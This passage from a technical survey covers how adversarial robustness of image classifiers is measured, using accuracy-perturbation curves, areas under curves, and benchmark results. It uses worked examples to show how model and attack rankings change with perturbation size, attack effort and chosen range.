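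Taking the best of many runs also favors attacks that are run more times. An attack with three settings to vary has more combinations to try than FGSM, and each extra run can lower the edge but never raise it.

### Three ways to build a curve

Researchers had drawn similar curves before Šircelj and Skočaj called the accuracy-perturbation curve novel in their abstract. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues measured accuracy for each combination of attack and ε. In 2019, *Adversarial Robustness Curves* proposed replacing measurements at a single perturbation size with curves, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommended curves as one of the most useful diagnostics for a defence. Šircelj and Skočaj's more distinctive contributions were the sweep over hyperparameters and the wrap for comparing the resulting clouds.

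All these curves estimate the same ideal curve. Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify image i, with dᵢ = 0 if the model is already wrong. In the definition used by *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), the ideal curve is the share of images whose smallest perturbation is larger than ε:

ρ(ε) = (number of images with dᵢ > ε) / n

Here n is the number of test images. An attack finds only upper bounds on the distances, so its curve can lie above the ideal curve but not below it. Researchers can estimate the ideal curve in three ways.

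| Method | Procedure | Horizontal axis |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | Run the attack on the whole test set at many settings; record one accuracy for each run | Measured perturbation, or the ε used |
| Searching | For each image, search for the smallest ε at which a fixed-budget attack succeeds | Budget |
| Counting | Run a minimum-norm attack once; count the distances above each ε | Budget |

Rerunning works for any attack, and the horizontal axis can show the size of the perturbation that the attack actually produced, which can differ from the nominal setting. FGSM with ε = 0.3 changes an MNIST image by 8.4 in ℓ2 if all 784 pixels move by the full amount. If clipping to the valid pixel range cancels the change at half of the pixels, the size is 5.9. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) identifies a similar problem with multiplying gradients from different loss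 functions by the same constant. The gradients may differ in magnitude, so the resulting perturbations may differ in size. It therefore compares the loss functions on ImageNet twice, with equal multipliers and then with equal perturbations.

Searching gives each image its own budget, which removes FGSM's disadvantage in the DeepFool paper. The search can be binary, halving the range of candidate values at each step. Ten steps narrow the range by a factor of 1,024 and require running the attack about ten times on each image.

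Counting takes the least computation because it requires only running a minimum-norm attack once, sorting the distances, and moving a threshold along the list. Dong and colleagues used counting for minimum-norm attacks and searching for fixed-budget attacks, so both kinds produced curves over the same budgets.

### Ten images

Suppose that two minimum-norm attacks, A and B, run against the same model on ten images and find these distances:

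| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Attack B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 12 | 9 |

The model misclassifies image 1 without any attack. Both attacks have a median distance of 3.5, so a study that reported only medians would call them equal. Counting the distances above each budget gives a different picture:

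| ε | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy under B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

At ε = 2, accuracy is 0.6 under A and 0.5 under B, so B is the stronger attack. At ε = 8, it is 0.1 under A and 0.3 under B, so A is stronger. B finds very small perturbations on images 3, 5 and 6 but does badly on most of the harder images.

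Combining the two attacks gives a better estimate of the model's robustness than either curve. At ε = 2, the lower curve shows an accuracy of 0.5, but an attacker who ran both attacks and kept the smaller perturbation for each image would leave only images 7 to 10 unbroken, lowering the accuracy to 0.4. A min wrap has the same limitation as the separate curves. If different settings break different images, the lowest accuracy from any single run is higher than the accuracy after combining the runs image by image.

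### When the methods disagree

The three methods agree if the horizontal axis shows the budget and the attack succeeds on each image at every budget at or above that image's minimum distance. They can disagree if either condition fails.

Plotting the average perturbation breaks the second condition. Attack A changes the ten images by 4.1 on average and makes the model misclassify all of them, so a rerun plot would show one point with an accuracy of 0 at size 4.1. But four of the images need a perturbation larger than 4.1, so the accuracy at ε = 4.1 is 0.4. Plotting the average size would give attack A the same unfair advantage over a fixed-budget attack that DeepFool had over FGSM in 2015. A plot that combines DeepFool with FGSM should therefore put the budget on the horizontal axis. For a minimum-norm attack such as DeepFool, this means finding the accuracy at each budget by counting the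 images that need a larger perturbation.

The other condition often fails for single-step attacks. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image. Apart from clipping, raising ε only moves the image further along the same straight line. If the line passes through a region that the model misclassifies and comes out on the other side, the attack succeeds at a medium ε and fails at a larger one. Suppose FGSM runs on five images with the following results:

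| Image | Values of ε at which FGSM causes an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 2 and above |
| 4 | 6 and above |
| 5 | None up to 8 |

Rerunning FGSM at each ε gives an accuracy of 0.4 at ε = 2, 0.8 at ε = 5 and 0.6 at ε = 6. Finding the smallest successful ε for each image instead gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 at the same values of ε. The true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a perturbation that fits within ε = 2 also fits within ε = 5. Wherever the rerun curve rises, the attack fails on some images that it fooled at a smaller budget. The plateau that Kurakin and colleagues observed for FGSM up to ε = 32 may be partly due to this, with some images returning to the correct label while others lost it.

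The repair requires no new attack runs if the researchers have saved the result for every image in every run. They count an image as broken at ε if any run with a budget of ε or less broke it, so the curve never rises as ε increases. The corrected curve no longer describes what FGSM does at each ε, but it is a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy.

A search can miss the same errors. A binary search between 0 and 8 would test image 1 at ε = 4, find that the model still classifies it correctly, and move on to larger values, where the attack never succeeds. Dong and colleagues therefore began with a line search over increasing values of ε and used a binary search only to refine the result. Testing ε = 1, 2, 3 and so on would find the error on image 1 at once, but would still miss an error region that lies entirely between two tested values.

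This problem should affect attacks with several steps less, because they can change direction and stop anywhere within the budget. It can still occur if the step size grows with ε, as it did in Dong and colleagues' BIM runs. A larger budget then sends the attack along a different path, which may miss an error that it found with shorter steps. Random starts have a similar effect, since a run of PGD can by chance succeed at one budget and fail at a slightly larger one.

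### The area under the curve is the mean distance

When curves cross, Wu and colleagues compare attacks by the area under each curve. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch used the area under the accuracy curve to compare defended models in *Optimal Transport As a Defense against Adversarial Attacks*. If the curve comes from counting distances and continues until accuracy reaches zero, the area equals the average distance.

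Each image counts towards accuracy as long as ε is smaller than its distance dᵢ. It therefore adds a strip of height 1/n and length dᵢ to the region under the curve. Adding the strips gives

∫₀^∞ ρ(ε) dε = (1/n) · Σ dᵢ

which is the mean distance. In the ten-image example, accuracy stays constant between whole numbers, so the area is the sum of the values in the table:

Attack A: 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 4.1

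Attack B: 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 4.7

The distances add up to 41 and 47, which gives the same means. A has the smaller area, so it is the stronger attack by this measure. But the full area contains no more information than the mean distance. The shape of the curve does contain more, since two attacks can have equal areas even though their curves cross several times.

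The area depends on how the curve is drawn. Joining the same points with straight lines, instead of holding each accuracy constant until the next image is misclassified, lowers the areas to 3.65 and 4.25. The ranking stays the same here, but areas from studies that draw the curve differently are not comparable.

The choice of range has a larger effect. If the curve stops at a maximum budget, every distance above that budget counts as equal to it. Up to ε = 3, the areas are 2.3 for A and 2.0 for B, so B wins. The two attacks tie if the range ends at 6.5, and A wins if it ends later. Reporting a partial area therefore still requires choosing a budget, although the choice affects the comparison less abruptly than it does at a single ε.

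### Averages over successes only

The identity also requires a distance for every image. Suppose that B has an iteration cap that makes it fail on images 7 to 10, the images for which it needed a distance greater than 5. It still succeeds on images 2 to 6, at distances of 1, 1, 5, 1 and 2. If a study leaves out image 1 and averages only over successful attacks, B's mean distance is 2.0. A succeeds on all nine images that the model originally classified correctly, and its mean distance is 41/9, or 4.56.

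B now appears to need less than half the perturbation that A needs, although the cap has only made B worse. Before the cap, B's mean over the same nine images was 47/9, or 5.22. Most of the apparent advantage arises because the two means are taken over different images. On the five images that both attacks break, A's mean is 2.4, so B is only slightly better, and it fails on all the harder images. The median over successes is also misleading, since it is 1 for B and 4 for A.

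Averaging over only the images that both attacks break would make the two averages cover the same images, but it would leave out B's failures. Even if failures count as infinite distances, B's median over all ten images is still 3.5, as it was before the cap. The curve includes the failures without any special rule. Under the capped B, accuracy is the same as before up to ε = 5 and then stays at 0.4 at every larger budget, while under A it continues down to zero.

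A flat end like this suggests a problem with the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises extending the horizontal axis until accuracy reaches 0%, and considers an attack without a perturbation limit incorrectly applied if it still fails on some images. In the example, the evaluator should raise B's iteration cap and rerun the attack before comparing averages.

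## Classifiers whose robustness ranking changes with the perturbation size

The ten-image example compared two attacks on one model. The curves of several models under the same attack can cross too. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert studied such crossings in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020). Of the 22 conference papers they examined, 12 had measured robustness at a single threshold (one value of ε). A shared threshold makes results from different papers easy to compare, but the ranking may hold only near that threshold.

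### A curve that plots error

Risse and colleagues used the robustness curve, which Christina Göpfert, Jan Philip Göpfert and Barbara Hammer had introduced a year earlier in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*. For a classifier f, the curve is

r(ε) = P(there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y)

P is the probability over inputs x and their correct labels y. On a test set, this probability is a fraction of the images, so r(ε) is one minus the accuracy ρ(ε) from the previous section. The curve starts at the error on clean images and rises with ε. The more robust classifier has the lower curve. An attack gives a lower bound on the curve because the curve plots error.

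The 2019 paper also defines a margin curve, which counts changes of prediction instead of errors. Every margin curve starts at zero. A useless classifier that gives every image the same label has a margin curve that stays at zero. The robustness curve avoids this problem because it includes the original errors.

### Two CIFAR-10 networks that change places

On CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues compared a normally trained network with networks from four robust training methods: adversarial training (AT), KW, MMR+AT and MMR-UNIV. KW, named after Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, trains a network to minimize a provable upper bound on its loss. MMR+AT and MMR-UNIV use a penalty that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein had already published most of these networks, with their own measurements, in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of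 Linear Regions* (2018).

In ℓ∞, adversarial training had the lowest error of the four robust methods at ε = 1/255, at 0.38, but the highest at 8/255, at 0.92. KW's error rose only from 0.43 to 0.73. Adding the measurements by Croce and colleagues shows roughly where the two methods changed places:

| ε | AT error | KW error | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0% | 38.9% | Croce and colleagues |
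| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | Risse and colleagues |
| 2/255 | 52.5% to 88.5% | 46.6% to 48.0% | Croce and colleagues |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | Risse and colleagues |

The figures at 1/255 and 8/255 come from attacks alone, so they cannot establish the true order. The ranges at 2/255 are stronger evidence because Croce and colleagues combined attacks with mathematical proofs on the first 1,000 test images. Each classifier's true error on those images lies within its range, and the ranges do not overlap, so KW is more robust on them at 2/255. Adversarial training is clearly better on clean images, so a weak attack cannot explain the change of order between clean images and 2/255.

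KW starts with more errors than the adversarially trained network but loses accuracy more slowly as ε grows, so which network is preferable depends on the perturbations it will face. The CIFAR-10 test set has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that always answers "cat" has an error of 90% at every ε. The adversarially trained network does worse than this at 8/255, which is a reason to be careful with rankings at thresholds where the errors are this high.

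The CIFAR-10 networks from Croce and colleagues were also small, with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and even the normally trained network misclassified about a quarter of the clean images. Their crossing does not show how often larger networks change rank, but larger networks can change rank too. When *Adversarial Frontiers* varied ε in ℓ2 in 2026, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

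### How many times the order can change

Risse and colleagues also proved that, for any two finite sets of thresholds with no value in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error at every threshold in the first set and the other at every threshold in the second.

Four images are enough to see how this works. Suppose that classifier A should win at ε = 1 and 3, and B at ε = 2 and 4. Place the images far apart, so that moving a decision boundary near one image has no effect on the others. We can then choose the distance from each image to its nearest error separately for each classifier:

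| | Distances to the nearest error | Error at ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Classifier B | 1, 3, 3, 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both classifiers have zero error on clean images, and the better one changes at every step. The same pattern works for any number of thresholds, n. At the k-th threshold, the worse classifier has an error of k/n and the better one has an error of (k − 1)/n. Neither classifier's error falls from one threshold to the next, whichever is better at each, so both curves are possible.

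The theorem shows that, without further assumptions about the data or the classifiers, measurements at a few thresholds cannot establish the ranking at any other threshold. But it is an existence proof that uses data and classifiers chosen to make the curves cross, so it does not show that ordinary training produces such classifiers, or how often the curves of real networks cross.

Two classifiers can change order many times as the perturbation size grows, but only a few of the leads can be large. Suppose the winner, the classifier with the lower error, alternates over n thresholds. The winner at each threshold was the loser at the one before, and its error cannot have fallen since. The higher of the two errors therefore rises by at least the new lead each time. Because error cannot exceed 1, the smallest lead is at most 1/n. With 20 alternating thresholds, at least one lead is 5 percentage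 points or less.

### A bend near the training threshold

A robustness curve is steep where many images have their nearest error at about the same distance, which a single error rate cannot show. Risse and colleagues observed that the slope can change near the threshold used in training and suggested that this may be a sign of overfitting to that threshold.

Adversarial training could plausibly produce such a bend. It penalises errors within the chosen ε but does not directly push the decision boundary any farther away, so many images may end up with a misclassified point just outside that region. Suppose two networks trained at ε = 2 both have an error rate of 30% at that size, but at ε = 2.5 one has an error rate of 35% and the other 70%. A table of results at ε = 2 would show them as equal, although the second network is much less robust to slightly larger perturbations.

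A network may do well on new images, but only up to the perturbation size for which it was trained. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images but poorly on new ones. A bend in the accuracy-perturbation curve can also have other causes, such as an attack whose settings work better at some perturbation sizes than at others. Retraining the network at a different perturbation size would help to separate these explanations, because a bend caused by the training size should move with it.

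An attack's errors can distort the slope even when it succeeds on every image. Croce and colleagues were able to measure such errors because a network of ReLU units, which output either their input or zero, is linear within each of many small regions of the input space. Their method has two steps:

1. Compute the distance from the image to the edge of its region, and the distance to the decision boundary as if the network were linear everywhere.
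2. If the decision boundary is closer than the edge, its distance is the exact minimum. If the edge is closer, the distance to the edge is a lower bound.

For a small network trained on German traffic signs, this gave the exact ℓ2 distance for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images. The Carlini-Wagner attack's perturbations were at least 10% too long on 18.5% of the test images, at least 20% too long on about 9%, and 235% too long in the worst case. Such errors move part of the curve to the right, and they can create or hide a bend if they are concentrated at certain distances.

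### Rankings in other norms

Risse and colleagues caution that a robustness ranking measured in one norm may not hold in another. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* helps to explain why. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve along the horizontal axis. The amount depends on the classifier's weights, so a change of norm can rescale two classifiers' curves differently and reverse their ranking.

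Take the input (1, 0.8). Classifier A uses the sign of the first value, and classifier B uses the sign of the sum of both values. The earlier formula for linear scores gives these distances to their decision boundaries:

| | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 | 1 |
| Classifier B | 1.27 | 0.9 |

B is more robust in ℓ2, and A is more robust in ℓ∞.

When the decision boundary is curved, the shape of even a single classifier's accuracy-perturbation curve can depend on the norm. The 2019 paper gives an example in which the boundary is a parabola and every data point is at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from it, so the ℓ2 error jumps from zero to one at ε = 1. In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the same points lie at various distances from the boundary, so the error rises in several steps.

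Robustness in ℓ∞ carries over to other norms in a limited sense. A perturbation's ℓ∞ length never exceeds its ℓ2 length, so a model that withstands every ℓ∞ change up to ε also withstands every ℓ2 change up to the same ε. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* concludes that showing robustness in ℓ∞ is enough for the other norms, but the guarantee covers only small ℓ2 changes. On CIFAR-10, robustness at 8/255 in ℓ∞ guarantees robustness in ℓ2 only up to 0.031, while changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74.

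### Choosing ε from the distances between classes

A full curve still needs a sensible range of perturbation sizes, because every classifier that uses more than one label fails on some images if the perturbations are large enough. Risse and colleagues argue that ε should be chosen to suit the dataset, because whether a perturbation is small or large depends on the dataset, in particular on the distances between images of different classes.

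In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest of these distances in ℓ∞ for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Typical ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
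| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

If two images of different classes are 0.2 apart, the point halfway between them is 0.1 from each. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can turn either image into that point, and no classifier can give it both labels. This conflict cannot occur when ε is less than half the smallest distance between images of different classes. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier which assigns each input to the nearest class would then be both accurate and robust. But building it would require knowing everywhere that each class can occur, and a finite set of images does not provide that information.

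*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) applies the argument to random corruptions with a rule that sets the test distance at half the smallest distance between classes. The rule avoids an arbitrary choice, but a few bad images can determine the result. SVHN contains one image that appears twice with different labels, which would make the smallest distance zero. Yang and colleagues had to remove three of its 73,257 training images to get the figure in the table. A test distance slightly above the rule's limit may also create a conflict for only one pair of images in the dataset.

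For the two CIFAR-10 networks, half the smallest distance is about 27/255. Both 1/255 and 8/255 are well below that, so the distances can't be used to choose between the two rankings. The choice has to be based on the perturbations that matter in the intended use.

The distances between classes also don't determine how robust a trained network will be. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ways that left the pictures recognizable, then trained new networks on the altered images. Clean accuracy stayed about the same, but robust accuracy changed considerably. For example, a training method with provable guarantees reached a robust error of 3.0% on MNIST images with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1, compared with 37.7% on the original images. Ding and colleagues found that datasets with the same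 distance between classes could still differ in robust accuracy. An ε that is a fixed fraction of this distance can therefore be a much harder test on one dataset than on another.

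## Two early benchmarks: curves for attack effort and areas under curves

The ranking of the CIFAR-10 networks in the previous section changed as the perturbation budget grew. Rankings can also change at a fixed budget when the attack gets more computation, which a plot of accuracy against ε does not show. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, therefore also plots accuracy against the attack's effort.

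Their 2020 benchmark tested 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Two of the models were normally trained networks, included for comparison. Five of the attacks were white-box. The other ten were black-box, meaning the attacker has no access to the model's gradients. Four of these built their perturbations on a substitute network, four used the model's output scores, and two used only the predicted label.

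### Accuracy against attack strength

Dong and colleagues drew an accuracy-perturbation curve for each attack at a fixed number of steps or queries, depending on the attack. They then fixed ε and plotted accuracy against that number, which they called attack strength. For CIFAR-10, they fixed ε at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 1.0 in ℓ2.

The second curve is necessary because attacks with ten steps and a thousand steps test a model very differently, even at the same ε. Suppose one model's accuracy reaches zero after 10 steps and another's after 100. Both have a robust accuracy of zero, but Dong and colleagues consider the second more resistant to the attack. The difference matters little if the attacker has a copy of the model, since running 100 steps on one image is quick. It matters more if the attacker has to query a remote system that charges for each query or blocks suspicious users.

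The curve also helps to check the attack. If accuracy is still falling at the largest number of steps, the attack needs more steps. If accuracy has levelled off, running the same attack for longer will not help much, although a different attack might.

These are some of the benchmark's results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞:

| Model | Clean accuracy | FGSM (1 step) | BIM (20 steps) | DeepFool (up to 100 steps) | NATTACK (up to 20,000 queries) |
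|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 56.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 60.6% | 55.8% |
| Convex | 66.3% | 36.6% | 34.3% | 32.9% | 33.1% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 35.9% | 48.6% |
| ADP | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 28.7% | 2.4% |

PGD-AT and TRADES are forms of adversarial training. Convex is a provable training method related to KW from the previous section. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions, and ADP combines several networks trained to differ from one another. NATTACK is a black-box attack that learns a distribution of perturbations likely to cause errors.

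ADP is 19 percentage points more accurate than Convex under FGSM but 22 points less accurate under BIM. The budget is the same in both tests, so an evaluator who ran only FGSM, the single-step attack, would choose the wrong model. ADP and PGD-AT also have the same accuracy under FGSM, 56.0%, but differ by 36 points under BIM.

Even BIM overstates ADP's robustness, because NATTACK lowers ADP's accuracy to 2.4% without using gradients. A white-box attacker could also run NATTACK, so ADP's accuracy under BIM is a loose upper bound on its white-box accuracy. Either 20 steps are too few for BIM, or ADP's gradients don't reliably lead to inputs that it misclassifies. Testing ADP against BIM with more steps would help to distinguish these explanations.

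RSE shows the opposite pattern, with 23.5% accuracy under BIM and 48.6% under NATTACK. NES, another black-box attack with a limit of 20,000 queries, leaves it at 79.7%, the highest accuracy of any of the eight CIFAR-10 models under that attack. Dong and colleagues think RSE's random predictions spoil the gradient estimates. Their white-box attacks avoid this by using the expected gradient over the random noise. An attack can therefore be weak even with many queries, and its curve can flatten while the model is still easy to fool.

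### Steps and queries are different units

The number of steps is a reasonable axis for a single attack, but not for comparing attacks that use different numbers of queries per step. A BIM step takes two queries, a forward and a backward pass. A DeepFool step on CIFAR-10 takes about 11 if it computes a gradient for each of the ten classes. NES, with the settings in Dong and colleagues' appendix, tries 100 random directions per step and evaluates the model twice for each, so it completes only 100 steps in 20,000 queries.

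The Carlini-Wagner attack also searches over the penalty constant c. Dong and colleagues gave it 100 optimiser steps for the accuracy-perturbation curve and between 10 and 40 for the attack-strength curve on CIFAR-10. If each value of c gets its own 100-step run, nine rounds of search take 900 steps.

The number of steps also interacts with the step size. At BIM's usual step size of 0.15ε, the attack needs seven steps to cover the full perturbation budget, so the left end of a BIM curve reflects the attack's inability to use the whole budget as well as its low effort. Measuring the effect of effort alone would require choosing the best step size for each number of steps.

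Building the accuracy-perturbation curve takes extra computation. For BIM and the momentum iterative attack, Dong and colleagues ran a binary search over ε for each image, with 20 steps per trial in the white-box tests and 10 when attacking through a substitute network. A white-box search with ten trials would use about 400 queries per image, whereas an attacker who already knows the permitted ε needs only one trial of 40 queries.

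Accuracy under attack depends on both ε and effort, but each curve varies only one of them. The accuracy-perturbation curve for BIM fixes the number of steps at 20 and varies ε, while the attack-strength curve fixes ε at 8/255 and varies the number of steps. We would have to vary both to learn whether two models would switch ranks at ε = 0.05 if BIM had 1,000 steps.

### Two pairs of models that change places

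Two common summaries of the same attack can give opposite rankings, as they do for RSE and Convex. Under BIM, the median distance to an error is 0.018 for RSE and 0.016 for Convex, so RSE looks more robust. But at ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), Convex is more accurate, at 34.3% against 23.5% for RSE.

The median distance is the ε at which accuracy falls to 50%, provided that images the model misclassifies without any perturbation count as distance zero. Both summaries are therefore points on the same accuracy-perturbation curve. RSE starts 20 points ahead on clean images and is still ahead at ε = 0.017, where its accuracy is above 50% and Convex's is below. The curves must cross between ε = 0.017 and 0.031, and the two summaries disagree because they fall on opposite sides of the crossing.

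The ranking depends on the attack here as well. At ε = 8/255, DeepFool reverses the order again, with RSE at 35.9% and Convex at 32.9%. Among the white-box attacks, DeepFool gives the tightest upper bound for Convex (32.9%) and BIM gives the tightest for RSE (23.5%), so Convex is ahead at this budget.

The ranking of PGD-AT and TRADES changes at least twice as the perturbation budget grows. PGD-AT is more accurate on clean images (87.3% versus 84.9%). TRADES leads by 8.5 points under BIM at 8/255 and is still ahead on the white-box curves at ε = 0.05. By ε = 0.15, PGD-AT is ahead again. This lead may have little practical importance, because 0.15 is almost five times the budget used to train the two networks, but it shows that a large lead at the usual budget can disappear at larger ones.

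Dong and colleagues concluded that researchers should report robustness mainly through curves. They used the same attack settings for every model and left the effect of those settings to future work. Their curves avoid the need to choose one ε or one number of steps, but some of the gaps between models may still come from settings that suit one model better than another.

### Ranking attacks by success, distance or cost

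An attack has a success rate, a perturbation size and a cost, and comparing attacks on one of these usually means fixing another. Suppose that three attacks on the same MNIST network give these results:

| Attack | Success at an ℓ2 size of 3 | ℓ2 size needed for 99.5% success | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 6 | 200 |
| B | 85% | 4 | 2,000 |
| C | 80% | 5 | 20 |

At a perturbation size of 3, the attacks rank A, B, C. At 99.5% success they rank B, C, A, and by number of queries they rank C, A, B. Each attack comes first once and last once, even though all the measurements are correct. The first two rankings are also hard to interpret because the attacks use different numbers of queries, and C might overtake the others if it could use 2,000 queries on restarts.

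Wu and colleagues' recipe, which divides the perturbation sizes into intervals and keeps the highest success rate in each, replaces the choice of a single size with a choice of range. The same procedure would work with intervals of query counts. But the area under the result depends on the intervals, as six runs of an imaginary attack show:

| Perturbation size | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
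|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 10% | 25% | 40% | 35% | 70% | 85% |

With three intervals between 0 and 3, the recipe keeps the runs at 0.8, 1.3 and 2.7. Straight lines between them enclose an area of

0.5 × (0.25 + 0.40)/2 + 1.4 × (0.40 + 0.85)/2 = 1.04

With six intervals, no interval contains more than one run, so the recipe keeps every run. The area over the same range, from 0.8 to 2.7, is now 0.93. The attack appears 10% weaker, although the attack and its runs are the same.

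Part of the difference comes from the run at 1.9, which did worse than the run at 1.3. The correction used for FGSM's rerun curve raises the success rate at 1.9 to 40% and the area to 0.96. The rest comes from the line between 1.3 and 2.7, which passes through 59% at a size of 1.9, though no run came close to that.

### The area under the accuracy curve for defences

Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, used an area to compare defended models. They argued that a defender does not know which perturbation size an attacker will choose, so a test at the size used in training is too narrow. Their measure is the Area Under the Accuracy Curve (AUAC):

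AUAC = (1/ε_max) · ∫₀^ε_max Acc(ε) dε

Acc(ε) is the accuracy under attack at ε, and ε_max is the end of the range. Dividing by ε_max makes the result the average accuracy over the range. Every budget has the same weight, as if the attacker were equally likely to choose any of them. The AUAC also equals the mean distance divided by ε_max, when distances longer than ε_max are counted as ε_max.

Bouniot and colleagues used two ranges, ending at 16 and 30 on the scale from 0 to 255. They judged that perturbations become visible above 16 and that people can no longer recognise the class above 30. They tested on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attacks were PGD with 10 steps and the trust-region attack, a minimum-norm attack, with 2,000 steps.

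Their own defence, Sinkhorn Adversarial Training (SAT), trains on adversarial examples and adds a penalty when the network's outputs for these differ from its outputs for the original images. A setting called σ determines how the penalty measures the difference. Two versions trained on CIFAR-100 have crossing curves under PGD:

| | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | AUAC up to 16 | AUAC up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
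| SAT, σ = 1 | 42.5% | 28.8% | 29.7% | 19.8% |
| SAT, σ = 100 | 47.1% | 24.0% | 27.6% | 17.3% |

The version with σ = 1 has the larger area over both ranges. But the other version is more robust at every ε below 5, so it would have the larger area over any range that ended there. For some endpoint between 5 and 16, the two areas are equal. Over that range, the AUAC could not distinguish the two networks, even though the σ = 1 version is almost 5 points behind at ε = 2 and almost 5 points ahead at ε = 8.

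The comparison also depends on the equal weights. If an attacker used only these two budgets and chose ε = 2 slightly more than half the time, σ = 100 would be the better choice. A defender who knows something about likely attacks can weight the budgets accordingly, but then has to justify the weights.

### How the range decides the winner

On CIFAR-10, extending the range from 16 to 30 changes the winner. Multiplying each AUAC by the length of its range gives the areas, and subtracting them gives the average accuracy over the added part:

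| SAT version, under PGD | AUAC up to 16 | AUAC up to 30 | Average accuracy from 16 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 10 | 44.7% | 28.1% | 9.1% |
| σ = 1 | 44.3% | 29.7% | 13.0% |
| σ = 0.1 | 39.9% | 28.2% | 14.7% |

The version with σ = 10 has the highest AUAC of the three up to 16 but the lowest up to 30. Even the version with σ = 0.1, which is almost 5 points lower up to 16, is slightly higher up to 30.

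The last column shows how little accuracy is left in the part of the range that decides this. The classifier that always predicts "cat" would have an AUAC of 10% over any range. By this measure, it is more robust than the normally trained network of the same design, which has an AUAC of only 5.8% up to 16 and 3.1% up to 30.

PGD's settings could also affect the right-hand end of the curve. With 10 steps of size 2, the attack can move each pixel value by at most 20 from its starting point. That is ample at ε = 8 but might be too little at ε = 30, which would make the measured accuracies too high.

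Bouniot and colleagues suggest using the AUAC to choose the perturbation size for adversarial training, but the best choice can depend on the range over which the area is computed. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with Mądry and colleagues' method and tested with the trust-region attack, training at ε = 4 gives a higher AUAC than training at ε = 8 when the range ends at 16 (52.6% versus 52.1%). When the range extends to 30, training at ε = 8 gives the higher AUAC (36.1% versus 34.9%).

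Changing the attack can have the same effect as changing the range. On CIFAR-100, Bouniot and colleagues compared SAT with ATDA, an earlier defence that also tries to align the network's outputs for clean and adversarial images. Both networks trained at ε = 8:

| | PGD, up to 16 | Trust region, up to 16 | PGD, up to 30 | Trust region, up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 29.7% | 27.8% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
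| ATDA | 28.6% | 30.2% | 17.1% | 19.6% |

Over both ranges, SAT has the higher AUAC under PGD and ATDA has the higher AUAC under the trust-region attack. The trust-region attack is stronger against SAT, whereas PGD is stronger against ATDA despite having only 10 steps. The lower AUAC for each network is the tighter upper bound. By that measure, ATDA leads 28.6% to 27.8% over the range up to 16, and SAT leads 19.3% to 17.1% over the range up to 30.

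Taking the smaller of the two attacks' distances for each image could lower these bounds further, but the areas do not contain the distances for individual images. AttackBench later combined a whole pool of attacks in this way and judged each attack against the resulting curve.

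## AutoAttack and RobustBench: comparison at one fixed perturbation size

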